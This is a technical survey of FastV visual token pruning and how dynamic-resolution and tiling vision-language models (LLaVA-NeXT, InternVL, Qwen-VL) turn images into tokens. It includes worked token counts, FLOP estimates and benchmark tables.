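# Visual token pruning on dynamic-resolution and image-tiling vision-language models

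## Visual tokens and the FastV pruning method

Visual token pruning reduces the computation a vision-language model needs to answer questions about an image. The model first turns the image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens, each representing a small patch, and a language model then processes them together with the words of the question. The visual tokens usually far outnumber the words, and many cover only background, such as sky or a tabletop. Pruning removes some of them, mostly without retraining the model, with the aim of keeping the answer the same.

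The best-known early method, FastV, dates from March 2024. Its inventors tested it mainly on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that turns every image into exactly 576 visual tokens. Many newer models cut large images into tiles or vary the token count with image size, so a single image can take thousands of tokens. Researchers have since proposed dozens of successors to FastV, but it remains a standard point of comparison. *Bifocal* (October 2026) includes it as a baseline, and *Multi-Image Visual Token Pruning in Large Visual Language Models* (2026) runs it on recent models such as InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL.

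### From image to answer

*Reducing Token Redundancy in LVLMs* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of pruning methods, describes a typical vision-language model as a three-stage pipeline. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a connector (or projector) converts those vectors into the format the language model expects, and the language model writes the answer.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B the encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces one vector per patch, 576 in total. The connector is a small two-layer neural network, which replaced the single linear layer in the original LLaVA (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023, the LLaVA-1.5 paper). The language model is Vicuna-7B. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), it has 32 layers and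 the encoder has 24. Each visual token enters the language model as a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same size as the vector for a word.

The input consists of a system prompt (general instructions to the model), the visual tokens row by row from the top of the image, and the user's question, in that order. It passes through the layers one after another. In each layer, the attention step first computes, for every token, a set of weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of those tokens' contents. The weight that token A gives to token B is the attention score that B receives from A. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A feed-forward network then transforms each token separately.

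In this design, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The visual tokens come before the question, so the question tokens can attend to the whole image but cannot influence the visual tokens.

The prefill is the model's first pass over the whole input, and it produces the first word of the answer. During this pass, the model stores intermediate results for every input token in the key-value cache, so it only has to process one new token for each later word. Yuan and colleagues point out that attention computation grows with the square of the input length in the prefill, but only in proportion to it in each later step. When the answer is short and the image takes up many tokens, most of the computation happens in the prefill, where removing visual tokens early can reduce it.

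### The benchmarks

Whether pruning "works" depends heavily on the questions. Yuan and colleagues advise that general question answering and captioning tolerate the removal of 70–80% of visual tokens, and that for reading text, documents or locating objects one should stop at about 40%. These are the tests that come up most often:

| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| GQA | Compositional questions about the objects in a scene and their relations |
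| MMBench | Multiple-choice questions on perception and reasoning, in English and Chinese versions |
| MME | Short questions on perception and cognition, with scores in the thousands |
| POPE | Questions on whether an object is in the picture, a test for hallucination |
| ScienceQA | School science questions with images |
| MMMU | College-level questions across many disciplines |
| A-OKVQA | Questions that need outside knowledge as well as the image |
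| VizWiz | Questions that blind people asked about their own photographs |
| Nocaps, Flickr30k | One-sentence captions for photographs |
| TextVQA | Questions about text that appears in photographs |
| DocVQA, InfoVQA | Questions about document pages and infographics |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts |
| OCRBench | Text recognition in many settings |
| RefCOCO | Drawing a box around the object that a phrase describes |

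MME and TextVQA scores need to be compared with care. For unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B, some tables give an MME score of 1,862 and others about 1,511, because the lower figure leaves out the cognition half. On TextVQA, many evaluations add machine-read text from the image to the prompt. *Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) removed this text because it sometimes lets a model answer without reading the image.

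### The observation behind FastV

In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first measured how the tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses distributed their attention over the input in each layer. They used 1,000 image-text pairs from captioning, question-answering and reasoning tests. Visual tokens made up about 64% of the input. In the first two layers, an average visual token received half as much attention as an average system prompt token. In the remaining 30 layers, it received only 0.21% as much. The system prompt received 85% of all attention in those later layers, although it carries almost no information about the task.

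The FastV paper's explanation is that early layers collect information about the image in a few text tokens, called "anchor" tokens, and that later layers draw on those instead of on the image. If this is right, most visual tokens are redundant by layer 2 and can be pruned.

The measurement supports the explanation only loosely, because a few of the 576 tokens could matter a great deal even if the average is low. Endo and colleagues later tested the anchor idea fairly directly, on a similar model with a different encoder. They recorded which tokens FastV kept, then ran the model again with all the other tokens deleted before the first layer, so that those tokens could not pass information to anything else. Scores hardly changed on most of their benchmarks, so the deleted tokens had contributed little to answering those questions, even in the early layers.

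### The algorithm

FastV has two settings: the filtering layer K and the pruned share R. It needs no training.

1. All tokens pass through the first K layers as usual.
2. At that point each visual token gets a score, based on the attention it receives.
3. FastV sorts the visual tokens by score and marks the lowest R percent. Text tokens are exempt.
4. It deletes the marked tokens from the sequence. The survivors keep their original position numbers, so the model still has a record of where in the image they came from.
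5. The shorter sequence goes through the remaining layers.

With K=2 and R=50% on LLaVA-1.5, 576 visual tokens pass through the first two layers and 288 through the other 30. A token deleted after layer 2 cannot return at layer 15, even if it would have been relevant there. But deleting tokens reduces computation in the feed-forward network as well as in attention, unlike methods that only make the attention pattern sparser.

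Papers describe the score in step 2 differently. Chen and colleagues define it as the "average attention-score one token received from all other tokens", and they kept that wording in the ECCV 2024 version. Endo and colleagues write that in practice the score is the attention from the last text token alone. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also describe it as the last token's attention, but their pseudocode takes a mean over the attention matrix without specifying over what. Their text and pseudocode would agree if the mean were over the attention heads. The multi-image study from 2026 describes the score as the attention from the output tokens.

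Later results are best read as using the last-token score. The last token comes after the question, so its attention can reflect what the user asked, whereas an average over all tokens includes hundreds of visual tokens that have no access to the question. This probably explains why Yuan and colleagues call FastV text-agnostic while Wen and colleagues class it as text-guided. Wen and colleagues also tried taking the scores from the last visual token instead of the last text token. On a test where the model must pick out the right image from three and check it for an object, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.8%, about the level of random pruning. The last-token and average scores also differ in which positions in the sequence they score higher, and this positional bias later proved to be one of FastV's main weaknesses.

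### The original results

Chen and colleagues report these scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The captioning columns use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The other two columns give the percentage of correct answers. In the rows with K=0, FastV removes tokens before they enter the language model. No attention scores exist at that point, so it chooses which tokens to remove at random.

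| Setting | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| K=2, R=50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| K=2, R=75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| K=2, R=90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |
| K=5, R=90% | 88.6 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 33.9 | 63.1 |
| K=0, R=50% | 100.9 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| K=0, R=90% | 7.0 | 53.2 | 66.8 | 34.7 | 40.4 |

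FastV can remove half the visual tokens after layer 2 and lower the average score by only 0.1 points. Removing 90% lowers the average to 55.2, and nearly all of the loss is in captioning. Scores fall by 28% on Nocaps and 36% on Flickr30k, compared with 9% on A-OKVQA. This makes sense because a caption has to cover the whole picture, while a multiple-choice question may depend on one object. Pruning after layer 5 instead avoids a good part of the loss.

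The MMMU score stays near 35% in every setting in the table, even with a randomly chosen tenth of the tokens. MMMU makes up a quarter of the average, and because it is insensitive to pruning in this model, the average looks steadier than it would without it.

The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B kept its average score of 73.6 at R=50% and lost 0.6 points at R=75%. Qwen-VL-Chat, an early model in the Qwen series, fell from 69.7 to 69.2 at R=50%. On OCR-VQA, the one test that required some reading, the 13B model kept its score of 0.55 with half the tokens and dropped to 0.54 with a quarter.

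*PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a rival method, reports slightly less favourable results for FastV on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With about the same compute as K=2 and R=50%, FastV lowered the average score on seven other benchmarks from 67.5 to 66.4, with GQA down 2.6 points and TextVQA down 1.0. It is still fair to say that pruning half the visual tokens causes "almost no loss" on this model.

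### Random dropping and pooled tokens

Two of the ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) in the FastV paper deserve more attention than the main table. Chen and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B themselves for these two, which gave slightly different baseline scores.

| Version | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, all tokens | 100.3 | 70.2 | 78.5 | 34.5 |
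| FastV, K=2, R=50% | 100.1 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 34.6 |
| Random dropping, K=2, R=50% | 99.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 34.2 |
| Trained on pooled tokens | 98.5 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 33.5 |

For the last row, Chen and colleagues trained a second model with a pooling layer behind the encoder, which halves the number of tokens from the start by averaging neighbouring ones. This model did worst, averaging about 1.5 points below FastV. They conclude that it is better to encode the image finely and prune than to train on a coarser version. The comparison slightly favours FastV, because its first two layers still process all 576 tokens, but it is plausible that pruning works better.

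Randomly dropping half the tokens after layer 2 lowers the average score by about 0.8 points, with most of the loss on Flickr30k. Random pruning still beats the model trained on pooled tokens on three of the four tests. Chen and colleagues present this comparison as evidence for the attention ranking, which does score higher than random selection. A more natural reading is that almost any selection works at R=50%, so the headline result is strong evidence that the 576 tokens are redundant but weak evidence that attention finds the right ones.

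Under harsher pruning, random dropping and FastV's attention ranking give different results, and random dropping often scores higher. In the FastV paper's main table, random dropping before the language model scores 53.2 on Flickr30k at R=90%, compared with 43.7 for attention ranking at K=2. The matching Nocaps score of 7 is so low that something other than missing tokens may be responsible, and both tests use the same captioning prompt. In *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, Peng, Du and colleagues (2025) compared nine methods, including random pruning, on LLaVA-1.5-7B under one protocol. With a third of the tokens left, random pruning averaged 52.3 and FastV 47.9, compared with 53.2 for the full model. More than half of the gap between random pruning and FastV comes from the Chinese version of MMBench, though. FastV scored higher on OCRBench, 27.0 to 24.8, so attention scores do seem to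 contain some useful information about where the text is.

Another ablation pruned text tokens instead of image tokens. Removing just the first half of the system prompt lowered the Nocaps score to 17.5 and left the model unable to give valid answers on A-OKVQA. Those tokens have almost no meaning, but the model cannot function without them, which is another reason to be cautious about treating attention as a measure of how much information a token holds.

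### What pruning saves

Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of one layer of the language model, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), as

4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

where n is the number of tokens, d the length of each token's vector and m the inner width of the feed-forward network. The first term covers the four d-by-d matrices that attention applies to every token. The second covers the comparison of every token with every other and the mixing that follows, and it is the only one that grows with the square of n. The third is the feed-forward network. With T layers in total and n̂ tokens left after pruning, the share saved is

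1 − [K·C(n) + (T − K)·C(n̂)] / [T·C(n)]

where C is the cost of one layer. For a 7B model, d is 4,096, m is 11,008 and T is 32. The table works this out at K=2 and R=50%, for the 576 tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and for 2,880, the maximum for its successor LLaVA-NeXT. Only visual tokens count here.

| | n = 576 | n = 2,880 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, all tokens | 93.3 billion | 520.9 billion |
| Share of the n² term | 2.9% | 13.0% |
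| One layer, half the tokens | 46.0 billion | 243.5 billion |
| All 32 layers, unpruned | 2.99 trillion | 16.67 trillion |
| All 32 layers, pruned | 1.57 trillion | 8.35 trillion |
| Saving | 47.6% | 49.9% |

The percentage of computation saved hardly changes for the longer sequence. At these lengths, the terms that grow linearly with n still outweigh the quadratic attention term that people often cite to justify pruning, so halving the tokens roughly halves the computation. The absolute saving is larger because the longer sequence requires 5.6 times as much computation before pruning. The same setting therefore saves 8.3 trillion operations per image instead of 1.4 trillion.

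The FastV paper reports a 45% reduction in computation for this setting on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its figures fit an input of 576 visual tokens and about 36 text tokens, which FastV never prunes. The paper gives the unpruned total as 99.3 billion operations, but by its own formula that covers one layer rather than the whole model. This does not affect the ratios. The last term of the formula should also be 3ndm, because the feed-forward network in Vicuna and related models has three matrices. The totals reported by Xing and colleagues are consistent with these corrections. In their figures, FastV reduces operations from 3.82 trillion to 2.01 trillion (47%) on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 20.8 trillion to 10.6 trillion (49%) on LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

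FastV reduces running time less than it reduces operations. When Wen and colleagues used it to cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 2,880 visual tokens to 320, operations fell to 12.8% of the original, but the time for a benchmark run only halved, from 36 minutes to 18. One cause is that FastV needs the full table of attention scores at the filtering layer, and FlashAttention, the fast routine that most systems use, never writes that table out. The speed test in the FastV paper avoids this problem by setting K=0, which drops tokens at random, so its results don't depend on attention scores. In that test, the 13B model took 0.341 seconds per question, about the same as the unpruned 7B model at 0.344, and answered more questions correctly (80.5% against 76.7%).

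### Two predictions for longer sequences

Pruning would therefore save the most money and time on the models that were not included in the original FastV experiments. Whether it is safe for those models depends on what their additional tokens contain.

As the number of visual tokens grows, a larger share of them may be unnecessary, because finer patches of the same scene look more like their neighbours while the question still needs the same few facts. Chen and colleagues saw a hint of this in video. Video-LLaVA uses 2,048 tokens per clip, and removing half of them after layer 2 raised its average accuracy on three question-answering tests from 0.48 to 0.49. They attributed this to the greater redundancy of video. The result is weak evidence for still images because the change is small and successive frames of a clip repeat each other in a way that the parts of a printed page do not.

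The other prediction is that more tokens carry more detail, so heavy pruning destroys the detail that higher resolution was meant to add. Xing and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B with five views per image (four tiles and a thumbnail of the whole) and again with nine. The extra views raised scores on DocVQA from 70.0 to 74.3 and on InfoVQA from 33.3 to 36.2, but MMBench fell from 68.7 to 67.4 and ChartQA from 64.0 to 63.0. The added tokens held information that helped the model answer questions about documents, but they seem not to have helped with general questions.

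Pruning may also do more harm in models that condense the image before the language model receives it, because, as Wen and colleagues reason, each token then holds more information. The FastV paper has a small example in InstructBLIP, whose connector compresses the image into fewer tokens. Pruning half of those tokens at K=2 lowered its score on SEED-Bench, a test of general image understanding, by 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

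If the first prediction holds, a model with a longer sequence should keep a larger share of its score than LLaVA-1.5 does when both keep the same fraction of their tokens. If the second holds, it should keep a smaller share, and its scores on text-rich benchmarks should fall first. Both could be true of the same model on different questions. Comparing models at equal fractions also favors the first prediction, because the model with the longer sequence keeps more tokens. Keeping 11.1% leaves LLaVA-1.5 with 64 visual tokens and LLaVA-NeXT with 320, which is more than half of LLaVA-1.5's unpruned total.

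## How LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL and Qwen turn an image into tokens

LLaVA-NeXT produces at most 2,880 visual tokens, with the actual number depending on the shape of the image. Other models follow different rules. Three families of open models appear most often in pruning studies on longer sequences: LLaVA-NeXT, which followed LLaVA-1.5 in January 2024; InternVL, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Qwen-VL, from Alibaba. *FP-Prune* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests pruning on all three. LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL use image tiling. Qwen's models from Qwen2-VL onwards use native dynamic resolution, encoding the whole image as one grid whose size determines the token count.

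Following one image through each model shows how they differ. The example is a page 1344 pixels wide and 896 high, about the shape of a presentation slide. One line of text, 28 pixels high, starts 224 pixels from the top and runs across the full width.

### LLaVA-NeXT: tiles rejoined into one map

CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, only accepts images of a fixed size. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* describes a way around this in an experimental model, LLaVA-1.5-HD, which cuts a larger image into tiles of the size that CLIP saw in training, encodes each one separately and puts the results back together. LLaVA-NeXT does the same with tiles of 336 by 336 pixels. The announcement by LLaVA (2024) calls the technique AnyRes and refers readers to the earlier paper for details. Two pieces of code fill in the rest: *mm utils*, a file of LLaVA's image-preparation functions, and the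 LLaVA-NeXT implementation in vLLM, a program for running language models. Together they give these steps:

1. The model chooses a grid of tiles. The options are two by two, or a single row or column of two, three or four. For each option, the code works out how large the image would be when scaled to fit, and it picks the one that preserves the most pixels of the original. If several options tie, it picks the one with the least empty space.
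2. It scales the image to fit the grid without changing its proportions, fills the remaining space with black padding and cuts the result into tiles.
3. It makes a thumbnail by squeezing the whole image into a 336-pixel square, whatever its proportions.
4. CLIP encodes the thumbnail and each tile separately, which gives 576 vectors for each, and the connector converts them for the language model.
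5. The model joins the vectors from the tiles into one large map, removes the rows or columns that contain only padding, and adds a special token to the end of each remaining row. These row-end tokens mark the width of the image, which now varies.
6. The language model receives the 576 thumbnail tokens first and then the map, row by row.

The example page gets the two-by-two grid, where it fits at 672 by 448 pixels. A row of four tiles is exactly 1,344 pixels wide but only 336 high, so the page would have to shrink to 504 by 336. In the two-by-two grid, the page fills the middle two thirds of a square canvas. The joined map has 48 rows of 48 vectors, and removing the 16 rows of padding leaves 32 rows, or 1,536 tokens. Adding 32 row-end tokens and 576 tokens for the thumbnail gives a total of 2,144.

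A square image needs no padding and reaches 2,928 tokens. The usual figure of 2,880, which *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) also gives, is five times 576 and omits the row-end tokens. Implementations also differ slightly. The defaults in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* allow at most three tiles in a row, while the announcement lists four.

The variation in token count between images matters more than these details because, as *Bifocal* points out, a fixed token budget no longer corresponds to a fixed fraction of the sequence. A budget of 320 tokens keeps 11.1% of 2,880 tokens, but 14.9% of the tokens for the example page.

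This layout can encode a small image twice at the same resolution. Under the rules in the code, a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels goes onto a canvas of two tiles, because no grid has just one. The model enlarges the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, centres it on the canvas, across the border between the tiles, and later removes the padding around it. It then has 1,176 tokens for two copies of the same picture, one of them split down the middle. In principle, about half of these tokens could be removed without losing detail.

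With larger images, the thumbnail and the tiles serve different purposes. In a 7B version of LLaVA-1.5-HD, adding the thumbnail to the tiles raised the score on GQA from 62.9 to 63.8, on MME from 1,425.8 to 1,497.5, and on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions, from 31.9 to 35.1. The developers attribute these gains to the overview that the thumbnail provides, which also offsets some of the damage from splitting the image. *Global Compression Commander* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B with only the thumbnail and with only the tiles. The thumbnail did better on ScienceQA and MMBench, while the tiles did better on TextVQA and POPE. Some later pruning methods use the thumbnail to decide which tile tokens to keep.

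LLaVA-NeXT also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its training data, which makes the two harder to compare. According to the LLaVA announcement, the developers added DocVQA, synthetic documents, ChartQA and other sets of charts and diagrams, and removed a captioning set that uses the same training images as TextVQA. The 13B model's TextVQA score rose from 61.3 to 67.1, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the additional tokens. Pruning losses are also harder to compare, because a model that has learned to read documents may rely more on small details regardless of its sequence length.

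### InternVL: one tile after another

InternVL's tiles measure 448 by 448 pixels. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), the report on InternVL 1.5, introduced them with up to 12 tiles per image in training and up to 40 in testing. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the later versions have kept this approach. With the common limit of 12 tiles, it works like this:

1. The model considers every grid of up to 12 tiles and chooses the one whose proportions come closest to those of the image.
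2. It resizes the image to fill that grid exactly. This avoids padding but can distort the image slightly.
3. It cuts the image into tiles. If there is more than one, it appends a thumbnail, also 448 by 448 pixels, as the InternVL2.5 settings in *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) show.
4. The encoder divides each tile into 32 by 32 patches and produces 1,024 vectors, without access to the other tiles.
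5. An operation called pixel unshuffle joins the four vectors of each two-by-two block of patches end to end, and the connector turns the long vector into a single token. Each tile now has 16 by 16 tokens, or 256.
6. The language model receives all 256 tokens of the top-left tile, then all those of the tile to its right, and so on through the grid. The thumbnail comes last.

*Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the InternVL 2.5 report, also gives 256 tokens per tile. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes the same merging in InternVL3.5. Unlike the pooling layer that Chen and colleagues tried on LLaVA-1.5, pixel unshuffle does not average neighbouring vectors, so a merged token can hold separate information about four patches.

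The example page fits a grid of three by two tiles exactly, so the model doesn't have to resize it. Six tiles and the thumbnail make 7 × 256 = 1,792 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) uses the same calculation to get 1,280 tokens for an 896 × 896 pixel image, which has four tiles and a thumbnail.

InternVL matches the tile grid to the proportions of the image, so the token count depends more on the image's shape than on its size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* found that changing the input size left the number of tiles unchanged for most questions. Downsampling, a common baseline for pruning, may therefore save no tokens on InternVL unless one also lowers the tile limit.

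*InternVL-X* (2025) criticises this rule as inefficient for small, elongated images. For example, a banner of 448 by 112 pixels would fit into a quarter of one tile, but InternVL enlarges it to a row of four tiles to match its 4:1 aspect ratio and adds a thumbnail, for 1,280 tokens in total. The enlargement adds no new information, so these tokens should be highly redundant. *InternVL-X* proposes limiting the number of tiles by the image's area, which would give the banner one tile.

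Two later changes to InternVL affect how to interpret pruning results. InternVL3 introduced a position encoding called V2PE, which can increase the position number by less than one per visual token, so a long sequence of image tokens takes up a shorter range of positions. The "Flash" variants of InternVL3.5 include a component called ViR, which can reduce a tile to 64 tokens if it classifies the tile as simple enough. Pruning a Flash model would therefore remove tokens from an already shortened sequence, whereas the standard InternVL3.5 models always use 256 tokens per tile.

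### Qwen: one grid with rows and columns

Qwen2-VL, released in 2024, does not split images into tiles. *Focus, Don't Prune* (2026) describes the model's native dynamic resolution as adapting to the scale of the input image. The model rounds the height and width to multiples of 28 pixels and resizes the image further only if its size falls outside limits that the user can set. The encoder divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and processes them all together. A small network then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the language model receives the tokens row by row.

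The example page becomes 32 rows of 48 tokens, or 1,536 in total, with no thumbnail and no row-end tokens. The earlier small banner would take 64 tokens, a twentieth of what InternVL uses.

Qwen2-VL also encodes token positions differently. The language models in LLaVA-NeXT and most InternVL versions use ordinary rotary position embedding (RoPE), which gives each token a single position number. In each attention head, a token has a query vector and a key vector, and the attention score depends on how well one token's query matches another's key. RoPE rotates parts of these vectors by angles proportional to the position number, so positions m and n affect the score only through their difference, m − n.

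This distance is a poor measure of how close two tokens are in an image. In LLaVA-NeXT's map of the example page, a token's right-hand neighbour is one position away, but the token directly below it is 49 positions away.

Qwen's multimodal version, M-RoPE, gives each token three numbers, for time, height and width, and assigns a different part of the query and key vectors to each. If an image begins at position s, the token in row r and column c gets the position

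(s, s + r, s + c)

with r and c counted from zero. The time component stays the same throughout a still image and only varies in video. A text token has the same number in all three places, so for text M-RoPE works exactly like RoPE. The text after an image continues from the highest number so far. On the example page, which has 48 columns, the question starts 48 positions after the beginning of the image, although 1,536 tokens lie in between.

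This design seems well suited to pruning. *PixelPrune* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that Qwen3-VL can handle a subset of patches as long as they keep their original coordinates, because the model takes spatial layout from those coordinates and not from the order of the sequence. Patches can therefore be deleted without scrambling the layout, but their content is lost.

Qwen2.5-VL keeps the same token size and, for still images, the same position scheme. Most layers of its encoder restrict attention to windows of 112 by 112 pixels to save computation, and only four layers let every patch attend to the whole image. These windows are a milder form of tiling, since information can still cross their borders in those four layers.

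Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and again merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The example page takes 28 rows of 42 tokens, or 1,176 tokens, 23% fewer than in Qwen2-VL.

Qwen3-VL also adds DeepStack, a second route from the encoder into the language model. Vision-language models usually pass on the output of only one encoder layer, normally near the end. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate layers, which tend to hold more local detail, and merges them into the same grid as the visual tokens. It then adds one set to the visual tokens after each of the first three layers of the language model. This gives the visual tokens more information without lengthening the sequence.

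FastV usually prunes after layer 2, before DeepStack adds the third set of vectors, so it ranks tokens without using that set. The pruning code must also delete the pruned tokens' vectors from the third set, or the set will no longer line up with the remaining tokens.

Gemma 4, Google's open model family from 2026, lets the user choose a token budget between 70 and 1,120, then scales the image to fit while preserving its proportions. The sequence length therefore depends at least as much on the user's choice as on the image's original size.

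### What the encoder costs

Encoding an image as a single grid takes more computation than encoding it in tiles. In InternVL, each patch of the example page attends to the 1,024 patches of its own tile, which makes about 7.3 million pairs of patches per layer across the six tiles and the thumbnail. In Qwen2-VL, all 6,144 patches can attend to one another, which makes 37.7 million pairs.

Early-layer pruning cannot reduce encoding time, because the encoder has finished by the time the language model starts. In measurements by Wang and colleagues on images of 4096 by 4096 pixels, the encoder took 86% of the prefill time in the 2B version of Qwen3-VL, 72% in the 4B version and 75% in the 8B version. Even if pruning eliminated the language model's share of the prefill time, the 8B model would save only a quarter of the total. The encoder's share is lower for smaller images, so this limit matters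 most for very large images, which seem to need pruning most.

### The same line of text in each sequence

The table shows how each model turns the example page into tokens. Token positions are counted from the first visual token, and the totals leave out the markers that some models place before and after an image. "Detail tokens" are all visual tokens except those for the thumbnail and the row ends.

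| | LLaVA-NeXT | InternVL2.5 and 3.5 | Qwen2-VL and 2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which the model encodes the page | 672×448 | 1344×896 | 1344×896 | 1344×896 |
| Detail tokens | 1,536 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 1,176 |
| Thumbnail tokens | 576 | 256 | none | none |
| Row-end tokens | 32 | none | none | none |
| Total | 2,144 | 1,792 | 1,536 | 1,176 |
| Page area per detail token, in pixels | 28×28 | 28×28 | 28×28 | 32×32 |
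| Page area per thumbnail token, in pixels | 56×37 | 84×56 | – | – |
| The line of text in the detail tokens | 969–1,016 | 129–144, 385–400, 641–656 | 385–432 | 295–336 |
| The line of text in the thumbnail | 145–168 | 1,601–1,616 | – | – |

LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL and Qwen2-VL all produce 1,536 detail tokens for this page, each covering the same area. LLaVA-NeXT first shrinks the page to half its width and height, which discards three quarters of the pixels before encoding. The other two encode every pixel and then merge the resulting tokens. A letter 10 pixels high is 5 pixels high when it reaches LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, so some of the small text may be lost before any pruning starts. LLaVA-NeXT has the longest sequence of the four models and probably the least detail.

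The agreement also depends on the page size. Wang and colleagues report that a DocVQA page averages 1775 by 2082 pixels after preparation for Qwen3-VL, which turns it into roughly 3,600 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. By the rules above, LLaVA-NeXT would use 2,544 tokens for a page of that size, and each detail token would cover about 43 by 43 pixels. InternVL would reach its limit of 12 tiles, with 3,328 tokens and about 37 by 33 pixels per detail token. As pages get larger, the tiling models reach their maximum token counts and each detail token covers more pixels. Qwen3-VL keeps its tokens the same size and adds more of them until it reaches the user's limit, which was 16,384 tokens at the setting Wang and colleagues used.

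Tile borders can also split words. Suppose that "temperature" in the example line crosses InternVL's first vertical border, 448 pixels from the left, with "temper" in one tile and "ature" in the next. The encoder processes the tiles separately, so none of its vectors for these two tiles can represent the whole word. The language model has to combine the two parts, but "temper" ends at token 144 and "ature" begins at token 385, with 240 other tokens in between. If pruning removes either part, the remaining fragment may be misleading.

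LLaVA-NeXT has a vertical tile border in the middle of the page, and its encoder also processes the two halves of a word on that border separately. But the model rejoins the tiles into full rows, so the halves are next to each other in the sequence, at tokens 992 and 993. The split would be worse for a line of text exactly halfway down the page. In both models, the horizontal border would cut the line lengthwise, leaving the tops of the letters in the upper tiles and the bottoms in the lower ones.

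The thumbnail shows the word in one piece, but at lower resolution. InternVL's thumbnail shrinks the page to a third of its width and half its height, and LLaVA-NeXT's to a quarter of its width and three eighths of its height. A heading or a large picture will usually still be recognizable at that size, so it appears twice in the sequence. Small print may be legible only in the tiles, and then the tokens that cover it have no usable copy in the thumbnail.

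### Reasons to expect different pruning results

Each of these design choices could make pruning easier or harder. The last column of the table gives plausible expectations, not measured effects.

| Property | LLaVA-NeXT | InternVL | Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL | Why pruning might behave differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Up to 2,928, depending mostly on shape | 256 per tile, up to 3,328 with 12 tiles | Grows with image size | Long sequences may have more tokens to spare on simple images and more detail to lose on dense pages |
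| Merging before the language model | None | Four patches per token | Four patches per token | Each token that InternVL or Qwen loses may take more information with it |
| Repeated content | Thumbnail | Thumbnail, if there are several tiles | None | Large objects may survive heavy pruning because they appear twice; small text may not |
| Token order | Thumbnail, then full rows | Tile by tile, thumbnail last | Full rows | If attention favours late tokens, FastV would tend to keep InternVL's thumbnail and drop LLaVA-NeXT's |
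| Position encoding | One number per token, plus row-end tokens | One number per token, with smaller steps under V2PE | Row and column (M-RoPE) | Qwen's remaining tokens keep explicit coordinates; LLaVA-NeXT may lose its row-end tokens and with them the width of the image |
| Late injection of features | None | None | Qwen3-VL only, after each of the first three layers | Pruning after layer 2 ranks tokens before all their information has arrived |

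## What happens when FastV is run on newer models

The most direct evidence on these expectations comes from UniPruneBench, a test suite Peng and colleagues published in November 2025. They ran FastV and random pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3 (1B and 8B) and Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), along with a set of other methods that varies by model. FastV and the other methods that work inside the language model prune at layer 2 and keep 33.3%, 22.2% or 11.1% of the visual tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL, they limited each image to between 256 and 1,280 tokens, so the count still varies between images. They do not give the tile limit for InternVL3.

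### Three model families under one protocol

The published averages are not comparable across models because they cover seven tests for LLaVA-1.5, nine for InternVL3 and ten for Qwen2.5-VL. Five tests appear in all three lists, including SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which consists of multiple-choice questions about text-rich images. The table lists the score without pruning, the score when FastV keeps 11.1% of the tokens, and the relative change.

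| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 80.1 → 51.3 (−35.9%) | 90.3 → 88.0 (−2.6%) | 87.5 → 69.2 (−21.0%) |
| MME (scaled to 100) | 48.1 → 32.2 (−33.0%) | 86.4 → 76.5 (−11.5%) | 82.5 → 51.4 (−37.7%) |
| MMBench, English | 63.6 → 45.8 (−27.9%) | 85.8 → 80.0 (−6.8%) | 79.8 → 53.2 (−33.3%) |
| ScienceQA | 68.2 → 67.2 (−1.5%) | 98.1 → 89.0 (−9.2%) | 89.0 → 74.0 (−16.9%) |
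| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 38.8 → 36.2 (−6.8%) | 69.5 → 54.0 (−22.3%) | 69.6 → 47.0 (−32.5%) |

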